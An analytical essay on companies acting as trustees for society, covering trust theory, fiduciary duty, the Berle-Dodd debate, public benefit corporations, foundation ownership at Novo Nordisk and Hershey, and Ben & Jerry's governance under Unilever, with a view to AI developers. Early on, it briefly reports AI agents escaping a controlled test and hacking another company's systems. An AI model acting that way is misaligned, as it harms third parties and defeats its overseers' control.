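# Companies as trustees for society: organisational trust, fiduciary duties and the governance of AI developers

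## Trust, fiduciary duty and the idea of the company as trustee

A company acts as a trustee for society when the people who run it undertake to use their power on behalf of everyone it affects, not only its investors. Lawyers have argued about this idea since the early 1930s. It matters again because some frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar promises. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and its rival Anthropic has given trustees the power to elect members of its board.

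Outsiders have little basis for judging such a promise. Company staff decide which models to train, how long to test them and when to release them, and most of the evidence behind those decisions never leaves the company. Sometimes the company itself learns of a problem late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither company knew at first. Nobody outside OpenAI could have judged beforehand whether the test was safe to run.

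Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found distrust of AI brands almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world, while brands had strongly positive ratings in Africa, South America and Asia. Polls like these don't measure whether the companies deserve trust.

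### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) distinguished trust from trustworthiness, a distinction that much later research uses. It defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the other party that would justify this trust.

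Mayer and his co-authors reduced those qualities to three. Ability is competence within a domain, so a developer might deserve trust to build a powerful model but not to protect it from theft. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. A firm that openly pursued profit at any cost would be consistent, but it would lack integrity in this sense unless the person trusting accepted that principle.

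Ability, benevolence and integrity are separable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who is exceptionally able and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee might hesitate to confess a mistake because the manager could use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense.

They built the model for one individual trusting another, so it fits the relationship between a company and the public less well. Benevolence in their sense is an attachment to a specific person, and no developer can have that toward each of the people its models affect. They also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have dealt with each other enough to judge benevolence. If that is right, the public stays at the early stage more or less permanently, since hardly anyone deals with an AI company's directors.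 People must then judge the company by its record, above all by whether its actions have matched its words.

Cooperation does not require trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Predictability is also different from trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news from him. A society can therefore deal with a company it distrusts, provided that something outside the company deters bad conduct.

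In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the common aim of raising the level of trust. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill argued for trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", which requires evidence about who is trustworthy in what. Publishing more documents may not supply that evidence. *A Point of View*, a BBC essay on trust and trustworthiness, explains that many people will never find the material, will find it obscure, or will be unable to tell whether to believe it. On this view, a developer that persuaded the 74% to change their minds would have achieved nothing of value unless it had also earned that change.

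### What an ordinary trustee owes

The law has long dealt with people who must depend on someone they cannot supervise. Suppose a woman leaves her savings to a solicitor to manage for her ten-year-old grandson until he is twenty-five. The solicitor controls the money, and the boy is the beneficiary. The solicitor owes him a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to use power held for others in their interest.

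That duty has two main parts, loyalty and care. Loyalty forbids the solicitor to buy the investments for himself at a favourable price or to lend the money to his own firm. Care requires him to manage the fund prudently, keep records and take advice on what he does not understand. Loyalty also rules out generosity to third parties. As the Harvard law professor Merrick Dodd (1932) wrote in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, "It is not for a trustee to be public-spirited with his beneficiary's property."

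The grandson, or an adult acting for him, can demand the accounts and go to court, so he does not have to assess the solicitor's character. The court can undo a self-interested deal, order the solicitor to repay a loss, or appoint a new trustee. Five questions are therefore easy to answer for an ordinary trust but much harder for a company with a social mission: who benefits, who guards that interest, who can remove the guard, what outsiders can see, and who can go to court.

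If the beneficiary were humanity instead of the grandson, it could not sue, because it is not a legal person, and an individual suing on its behalf would normally have to show a right of her own. Nor could it tell the trustee what it wants or dismiss him for ignoring it. Charity law partly remedies this by letting a public official, usually the state attorney general in the United States, enforce a charity's purposes for the public. Some legal scholars would instead limit the duty to a group that can sue, such as a technology company's users.

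Even a willing enforcer would find that the beneficiaries' interests conflict. Early release of a model that is good at biology may help patients waiting for a drug, but also someone who wants to make a pathogen. Automation that lowers prices for customers can leave other people without wages. Trustees for two quarrelling grandchildren face a smaller version of this problem, but they have a written deed and a duty to be fair between two known people. A director who serves all of humanity can defend almost any decision as good for some part of it, which leaves a court very little to enforce.

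### Berle and Dodd

American lawyers debated this difficulty in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931 and 1932. Adolf Berle, a lawyer who later advised Franklin Roosevelt, began the debate with "Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust". He was worried about managers who enriched themselves. New corporation statutes had given directors wide powers, and scattered shareholders could neither follow nor stop what directors did with them. Berle argued that directors may use those powers only "for the ratable benefit of all the shareholders" (quoted in TriplePundit, 2015), meaning in proportion to what each one holds. He likened the rules on managers to those that protect a beneficiary when a trust deed gives the trustee broad discretion (reproduced in *Who Is Adolf Berle, Jr*, 2014). In practice this meant, for example, that a shareholder could stop directors from issuing new shares to shift control of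 the company, even if the issue did the company itself no harm.

The wider view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit is now called shareholder primacy. Dodd agreed with Berle about self-dealing but disagreed about the purpose of the company. He argued that the law permits and encourages business mainly because it serves the community. Centuries earlier, the law had required anyone in business to give adequate service at reasonable prices, and it still required this of railways and public utilities. He saw public opinion moving back toward that older attitude and thought public opinion ultimately makes law.

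Dodd anticipated the obvious objection that regulation can restrict how managers pursue profit without changing whom they pursue it for. He replied that shareholders of a large company were absentee owners, many of whom had never seen the property their dividends came from. He found it hardly thinkable that they would develop a professional spirit of public service, and if anyone did, it would have to be the managers. He quoted Owen Young of General Electric, who thought of himself as a trustee of an institution rather than an attorney for its investors. Young said those with an interest in the company included about fifty thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, its customers and the general public.

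Legally, a trustee for shareholders may not spend their money on other people. Dodd avoided this obstacle by treating the company as a real unit, distinct from its members. Managers would then owe their duty to the institution, which, like a doctor or a lawyer, could accept professional standards that went beyond the pursuit of profit.

Dodd claimed only that the law allowed this experiment, and he listed reasons why it might fail. Managers might identify too closely with profit-seeking investors. Less scrupulous competitors might make restraint impracticable. Asking managers to serve groups with conflicting interests might set them an impossible task and give them dangerous powers. He also noticed that managers had their own motive to call themselves guardians of every interest, since otherwise somebody else would take over the job of protecting workers and customers.

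Berle (1932) replied within the year, agreeing with Dodd as a matter of social theory that the heads of the great companies functioned "more as princes and ministers than as promoters or merchants". But they did not yet think of themselves that way, their lawyers did not advise them that way, and no mechanism existed to hold them to it. Weakening the duty to shareholders under those conditions, he argued, would give managers practically absolute power, and they would enforce their own claims on the company's wealth.

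Berle expected workers, customers and the community to gain recognised claims on corporate income, and he wanted the law to leave room for them. He did not base the existing duty to shareholders on any special merit of theirs, but he argued that nobody should give it up before offering "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He estimated that at least half the country, counting families and dependants, relied on corporate securities, and he feared that a careless change would leave many of those people in need of public relief.

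By 1954 Berle had accepted that the law had come to favour Dodd's position. Directors had won wide freedom to consider interests other than shareholders', but without the enforceable scheme of responsibilities that Berle had asked for in 1932. Any company that calls itself a trustee for humanity still has to provide such a scheme.

### The objection since 2019

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, dropped its endorsement of shareholder primacy and promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) used this statement to test how much such promises mean. They found that most of the chief executives had signed without seeking their boards' approval, before or after, which suggests they did not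 expect their companies to change course.

Their larger argument is about incentives. Only shareholders elect directors, and pay follows the share price. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. Shares made up 56% of the average outside director's pay, and on average 91% of a chief executive's pay depended on performance, measured largely in financial terms. Only three companies tied the chief executive's bonus to a quantified outcome for anyone other than shareholders. One was the hotel group Marriott, where employee satisfaction accounted for 1% of total pay and guest satisfaction for 2%.

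Many American states have statutes that let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and communities when they negotiate the sale of a company. With Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita also examined more than a hundred sales under these statutes. Company leaders bargained for shareholders and themselves, but generally not for anyone else. This is good evidence that merely allowing directors to consider other groups changes little, but weaker evidence about companies whose directors have a duty to do so, or about everyday decisions outside a sale.

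Bebchuk and Tallarita expect that letting directors cite many interests will do harm as well as disappoint. It makes directors harder for shareholders to discipline, as Berle argued, and legislators who believe companies will look after the public may put off laws that would protect it. Bebchuk and Tallarita want those laws, including labour protection, consumer regulation and carbon taxes.

Aneil Kovvali and William Savitt answered them in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. From their daily work, they reported that executives are under pressure to put share prices and quarterly earnings ahead of the health of their businesses and of society. They conceded that a broader model would not solve everything, but argued that business needs one to keep its legitimacy and that doing nothing should not be an option. Savitt practises at Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises company boards,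 so he is well placed to observe that pressure, but he also has clients who gain from more discretion. It is unfair to accuse opponents who are asking for legislation of doing nothing. Still, legislation can take years, and in the meantime directors have to make decisions under their existing duties.

The incentive argument also depends on shareholders choosing the directors, which is a limit that matters a great deal for AI developers. If somebody else chooses them, the incentives change, and Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence no longer applies directly. They did consider new rules for executive pay and board elections, but judged that a workable version would be difficult to design and very costly.

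### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has put part of Dodd's idea into statute through the public benefit corporation (PBC), which its legislature created on 1 August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business arm.

A PBC is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any positive effect on people or interests other than the shareholders as such. Directors must then run the company in a way that balances three things:

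- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The statute sets a generous test for directors but gives no formula for the balance. A director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make her an interested party. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or breached her duty of loyalty. This can protect her from paying damages, because Delaware companies may excuse directors from damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones.

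The public has no claim of its own, because section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or an interest that the company's conduct affects. Someone injured by a PBC's product can still sue under ordinary tort law, as she could sue any other company, but not on the ground that the directors gave her interests too little weight.

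Only shareholders with enough shares can bring that complaint. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a valuation of $100 billion, plaintiffs in an unlisted PBC would need $2 billion of its shares, a thousand times what they would need after a listing. Before a developer goes public, the people able to enforce its balancing duty are therefore likely to be its founders and largest investors.

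At least once every two years, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must give its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company may bind itself to publish the statement or to use an outside standard or certifier, but it does not have to do either.

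Shareholders can also end the arrangement. The subchapter sets no special vote for removing the public benefit from the certificate, so the ordinary Delaware rule applies: the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the voting shares approves it. Bebchuk and Tallarita did not study PBCs, but they inferred that writing a social purpose into a company's documents should not, by itself, deliver much to the people it names. The text of the statute largely supports this view. The form does give directors protection, which is useful to those who already want to show restraint. A board that turns down a profitable but dangerous project can point to a legal duty to weigh the danger, and an investor who sues over the lost profit will have a hard case to make.

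### Making a promise credible

A company that wants outsiders to believe more than this has to add something to the legal form. It needs a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be costly, visible or impossible. No such device removes the need for trust completely. In a lecture on trust and accountability that the University of Cambridge hosts, the speaker finds no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians, and concludes that we need trust precisely because every guarantee is incomplete. A company can nonetheless reduce how much it asks people to take on faith, and it has four main ways to do so:

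- It can give away control, by letting a mission guardian, a person or body with power to protect its social purpose even against its investors, choose directors or veto decisions.
- It can accept inspection, which gives outsiders a reason to trust or distrust it only if the inspectors do the work well enough to tell the difference, a condition spelled out in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*.
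- It can accept penalties that someone else has the power to impose, so that others can cooperate with it, as Mayer and colleagues explained, without having to trust it.
- It can stake money or reputation on its conduct, as a shop does by promising to take back unwanted purchases with no questions asked, an example from *A Point of View*.

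## Companies owned by foundations: Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Danish founders have long given control of their companies to industrial foundations. An industrial foundation is a self-governing non-profit body with a charter and a board but no owners, and it holds the controlling votes in a commercial company. Outside investors can own the other shares and collect dividends, but they cannot outvote the foundation or replace its board, which usually chooses its own successors. Industrial foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* puts the foundations' share of Danish private business at 10%.

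The founder cannot take back the gift of the company, which makes the commitment to long-term ownership credible. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) contrasts this with family ownership. Heirs may quarrel or sell, but a foundation has no heirs, and nobody can demand a dividend from it. Its charter normally makes keeping the company its most important task. An employee who turns down a better offer because she expects a secure job has good reason to think the same owner will still be there in twenty years. But the founder has promised only that the company will continue, not that it will be run for society. The public usually benefits indirectly, from what the foundation does with the dividends it receives.

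### Novo Nordisk's chain of control

Novo Nordisk makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company through its wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. According to its *Fact Sheet*, Novo Holdings has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes.

Those figures differ because Novo Nordisk has two classes of share, and an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page put the A shares at 24.07% of the capital in November 2024, and Novo Holdings owned all of them. For every 100 shares, the A shares carry about 241 votes and the B shares about 76, which gives the A shares 76% of the total. Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, which add a little over one percentage point to its share of the votes. Anyone can buy B shares on the stock exchange, but the A shares are unlisted and the foundation's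 articles forbid it to sell them, as Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* explains.

Most resolutions need only a simple majority, so the foundation can elect the shareholders' directors by itself. Employees also elect some directors. Changing the company's articles requires two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting. The foundation would normally need outside investors' support to reach that threshold, and outside investors could not reach it without the foundation.

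No investor can remove the foundation's own board. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile*, the Danish business authorities supervise the foundation to ensure that it follows the law and its articles. Its broad aims under those articles are to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to support scientific and humanitarian purposes.

### The new board of 2025

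In 2025 the foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company had lost its lead in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by half since January. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. Over the summer he pressed the company to name a new chief executive quickly. He then sought to replace the directors because he thought they had been too slow to respond to the company's decline in the United States.

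The directors offered to recruit a few people with new skills and keep the rest of the board for continuity. The foundation wanted a much larger change before the annual meeting in March. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six independent directors announced that they would not stand again. Lund said in a Novo Nordisk (2025) statement that the board had taken into account the foundation's majority of the votes. On 14 November the foundation made Sørensen chair of the company, and he remained chair of the foundation.

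Some large investors refused to support Sørensen. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained, and the pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025) reported that the dual role troubled investors even though there were calls for stronger leadership. A foundation's chair ought to judge how well the company's chair is doing, and Sørensen would now be judging himself. The protest could not have changed the result, because shareholders other than Novo Holdings own almost 72% of the company but have less than 23% of the votes.

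Sørensen did accept some limits. He gave up a third post, as chair of Novo Holdings, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that he would lead the company's board for only two or three years and find a successor in that time. In February 2026 the company nominated two experienced pharmaceutical executives as directors. *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026) reported that the Norwegian fund would still abstain again in the March vote on his re-election, citing concerns about the protection of shareholders.

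In the third quarter of 2026, Novo Nordisk's obesity sales rose 22% and the company raised its forecast for the year, but net profit was 16% lower than a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026). The new chief executive started before the new board did, so it is hard to attribute either figure to the foundation's intervention.

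### The attempted sale of Hershey

The American chocolate maker Hershey has a similar owner under a different body of law. In 1909 Milton and Catherine Hershey created a trust to support a school for orphans in Derry Township, Pennsylvania. In 1918, after Catherine's death, Milton gave the trust most of his fortune, including control of the chocolate company. The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. The trust owns the trustee's shares, so no outside shareholder can vote those directors out.

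By 2002 the trust held about a third of Hershey's equity and 77% of its votes, and the stake made up more than half of the trust's investments. In July the trustees announced that they were exploring a sale to meet their duty to diversify (Education Week, 2002). This was a conventional reason, since prudent trustees seldom leave most of a school's endowment in one company. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion (Fortune, 2016). Former pupils, residents of the town and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, objected.

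Fisher asked the local Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to make any sale conditional on its approval and to stop the trustees from committing to a buyer in the meantime. On 4 September, Judge Warren Morgan granted the temporary ban. A former chief executive of Hershey had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close duplicate plants. Morgan called the trustees' description of the sale process as only an exploration of options "an affront to the intelligence". He also doubted their reason for selling. Three years earlier they had told the same court that the school had accumulated about $750 million in income, more than it would ever need. Pennsylvania's statute on diversification also did not apply to trusts created before it passed in 1999.

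The trustees relied on the rule Dodd had stated seventy years earlier, that a trustee serves only the beneficiaries. Morgan replied that the general public is the ultimate beneficiary of a charitable trust, so the attorney general could ask whether a trustee was harming the public, even by using a power the trust deed gave it. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002) upheld the ban two weeks later, but only because Morgan had reasonable grounds for it. The majority left open how far the attorney general's authority went. Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that the attorney general could challenge a completed agreement that violated the trust's terms but could not act as a co-trustee while the trustees were still deciding. Otherwise, Pellegrini reasoned, the attorney general could take part in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania.

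No court decided that question, because the trustees settled and voted against selling. Morgan then lifted the ban, but he ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it again intended to sell control, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*.

Fisher made the trustees justify their decision before a judge, which the school's pupils could hardly have done themselves. It is less clear that he was acting for the pupils. Morgan suspected that the trustees were abusing their discretion and ignoring the founder's wishes, but the immediate harm he relied on was to Hershey's workers and the town. The deed named neither as a beneficiary, and a high price from Wrigley might have made the school richer. Pennsylvania elects its attorney general, which gives him a political reason to protect local jobs. His supervision also did not prevent later problems at the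 trust. In 2016 the trust dismissed its executive vice president, who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and its chief compliance officer, whose letter about feuds inside the trust had leaked.

### What the Danish data show

Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, since no owner gains personally from making managers work harder. Denmark has enough of these companies to test that prediction. Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with other Danish limited companies, about 50,000 in each year.

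| Before adjusting for differences between firms | Foundation-owned | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Managers leaving per firm each year | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The difference in size distorts several of these comparisons. Foundation-owned firms lose more managers each year because they have more managers. After adjusting for this, Thomsen and colleagues found that managers left foundation-owned firms less often than other firms, although the gap was less than half as large in a comparison with family firms alone. Foundations do lose patience, however. Managers of foundation-owned firms became more likely to leave after a loss, and this effect was stronger than in family firms.

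A more serious problem with the survival figures is that successful founders are the ones who create foundations. Suppose two people start companies in 1950. One company fails in 1965, and the other does well and is left to a foundation in 1980. The first counts against ordinary ownership, while the second counts in favour of foundation ownership from 1950, even though no foundation owned it for its first thirty years.

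Thomsen and colleagues acknowledged this and looked at companies that had already reached the age of thirty. By sixty, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had closed or been absorbed by another firm, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison excludes early failures, but it doesn't correct for the founder's choice, because someone who wants a company to last will pick a foundation for a business that already looks durable. Counting absorbed companies as failures to survive also favours foundations, since a foundation whose charter requires it to keep the company will seldom allow a takeover. When the researchers compared foundation-owned firms only with family firms, the difference in the rate of closures and mergers disappeared, so any committed owner may do about as well on this measure.

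They did not test profitability. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) had already done so, using the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, and found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than the rest. A later review of research from several countries, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), judged the model financially sustainable but warned that it depends on good governance, which is not guaranteed. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and remained financially competitive. The same selection problem affects these results, but they make it hard to argue that foundation control ruins a company.

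### Whether the record carries over to AI

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the experience of these companies does not carry over to OpenAI, because their foundations seldom have to choose between mission and profit. Hershey's trustees must keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can meet its first objective, a stable basis for the company, by keeping control. Its other objectives, supporting medical research, diabetes care in research hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all require dividends. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, which may mean giving up profitable projects. Fried and Reiter are more broadly concerned about guardians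 who can impose such losses on investors.

Much of what happened at Novo Nordisk supports them. The foundation replaced the board to restore growth, which the other investors also wanted, and it had lost money as they had. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings' assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* attributes the 34% fall to Novo Nordisk's lower value. At Hershey, the trustees were trying to sell at a high price, which would have suited other shareholders too.

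A shared interest in profit did not prevent a serious dispute at Novo Nordisk over who should pursue it and who should supervise them. Fried and Reiter expect conflict there to be "relatively minor", which seems too mild for a year in which seven directors left together. The ban on selling A shares could also set the foundation against investors if a bidder offered a high price. Hershey poses a different difficulty for their argument, because they treat earning income for the school as the trustees' sole duty, whereas Morgan held that trustees could not disregard the harm they did to other people. A foundation's mission may therefore coincide with profit on paper but diverge from it once a public official enforces the mission.

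The founders' choice of purpose also explains some of the harmony. At one Novo Nordisk annual meeting, a shareholder proposed cutting the price of insulin and other products whenever the return on equity exceeded 7%. Management advised shareholders to vote against the proposal, and the Norwegian fund followed that advice, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Novo Nordisk A/S*. A foundation with a duty to make medicines affordable would have faced a conflict over the proposal, but none of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated objectives mentions the price of medicines.

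For AI, the Danish evidence shows that a company can prosper for decades under a guardian its investors cannot remove. But it is little help in judging whether a guardian would hold back a lucrative product because it was dangerous. An industrial foundation might find this harder than an ordinary owner would, since its first task is to keep the company in business.

AI developers' need for outside capital is another obstacle. Thomsen and colleagues thought that foundation ownership would suit industries with heavy research spending and long time horizons, which might seem to include AI, but that it requires a company able to pay for much of its growth from its own cash. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in a single round in February 2026. Sørensen could take the chair over the objections of large shareholders because they could not outvote him and Novo Nordisk was not asking them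 for new capital. Investors in an AI developer that needs billions more from them can bargain over the guardian's powers each time it raises money.

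## Social missions protected in a takeover: Ben and Jerry's and DeepMind

A foundation that holds most of a company's votes can protect its purpose by refusing to sell, but founders who sell have to rely on what the buyer agreed to. In 2000 the founders of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's obtained a detailed contract from Unilever, a consumer-goods group. In 2014 the founders of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory, obtained commitments from Google that neither company has published.

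### The agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after the company sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted potential buyers. Unilever paid a reported $326 million and became the only shareholder. To get the deal, it agreed that its new subsidiary would have a board it could not control.

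Fried and Reiter describe how the contracts divided power. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran finance, operations and anything else the contracts did not assign to the board. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and the other nine went to independent directors, who elected the chair and their own successors. Unilever could dismiss an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

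The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. The mission covered eleven listed priorities, including sustainability, support for non-profits and opposition to growth hormones in dairy cows. The company's articles described the mission as progressive and nonpartisan, and it could evolve only in keeping with its history. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way it reasonably judged inconsistent with what the brand stood for. The board also directed the company's charitable giving, much of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

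Under this division, some decisions fell to both the chief executive and the board. Where to sell ice cream is an operational question, which belonged to the chief executive, but selling it through a licensee also uses the trademark, over which the board had a veto. If the agreement was breached, Ben & Jerry's as a company could ask a court for an injunction, but the contracts did not list suing on the company's behalf among the board's powers. Nobody tested this gap for more than twenty years.

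During that time Unilever and the directors settled their disputes in private, though the directors considered suing at several points. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board later told a court that it had objected because the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever had then kept the factory open. If so, the directors protected people whom no shareholder had any duty to protect.

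### The decision on Israeli sales

Since the late 1980s, Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and in the territory it has occupied since 1967. From about 2014, campaigners pressed the board to end sales in the occupied territory. In July 2020 the board, then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. The company rewrote Zinger's licence to cover only the State of Israel, but he kept selling in the settlements. Israeli law forbids businesses from refusing customers because of where they are, so he apparently had little choice.

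On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

More than thirty American states had laws against investing in, or doing business with, companies that boycott Israel. At least six, including New York, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued both Unilever and Ben and Jerry's. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying stakes in underperforming companies and pressing for changes, met Unilever's chief executive and advised him to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board the following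 July.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territory, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The independent directors sued days later, arguing that Unilever had given away a trademark they were responsible for protecting. The directors and Unilever settled in December, and Zinger kept his rights. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose in consultation with Unilever, and to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative. A later amendment set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

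The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups that Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that this was reasonable. That November the directors sued again over the unpaid money and what they called censorship of their public statements on Gaza. They later added a complaint about planned criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone.

### How the owner replaced the guardians

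In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a stake of just under 20%. At about the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Directors also had to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. Six of the eight directors had left by late January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who stayed had links to the parent company and Unilever.

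The merger agreement seems to rule this out. *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing by Ben & Jerry's Foundation, quotes section 6.14, under which Unilever "shall not" remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors request it in writing. The former directors call the change to the eligibility rules a purge. The owners say they lawfully applied the governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). On that view, a director who becomes ineligible has not been removed. If the courts agree, an owner can force out independent directors by changing the eligibility rules, despite the limit on removing them.

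On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. Most of the dismissed claims concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, including the alleged censorship. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), Castel found that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's was not one of them. The promise of an injunction therefore gave much less protection than it had seemed to, because the right to ask for one belonged to Ben & Jerry's, whose chief executive the owner appoints.

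The directors kept part of their case. They can challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's objection that the appointments were improper and a spokesperson's reply that the merger agreement called for them. The new directors have worked on civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may well care about the mission. But under the original design independent directors chose their successors,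 and these three joined after the owner's new rules had emptied the board.

Magnum also filed counterclaims in September, accusing Mittal of abusive conduct and of breaching her fiduciary duties to Ben & Jerry's and to Magnum. It alleged that she channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a non-profit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) quotes her lawyers, who called the counterclaims part of a campaign to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights. She is suing for defamation. Whatever the courts decide, a guardian of the mission who cannot enforce it on the company's behalf must now defend herself against these allegations.

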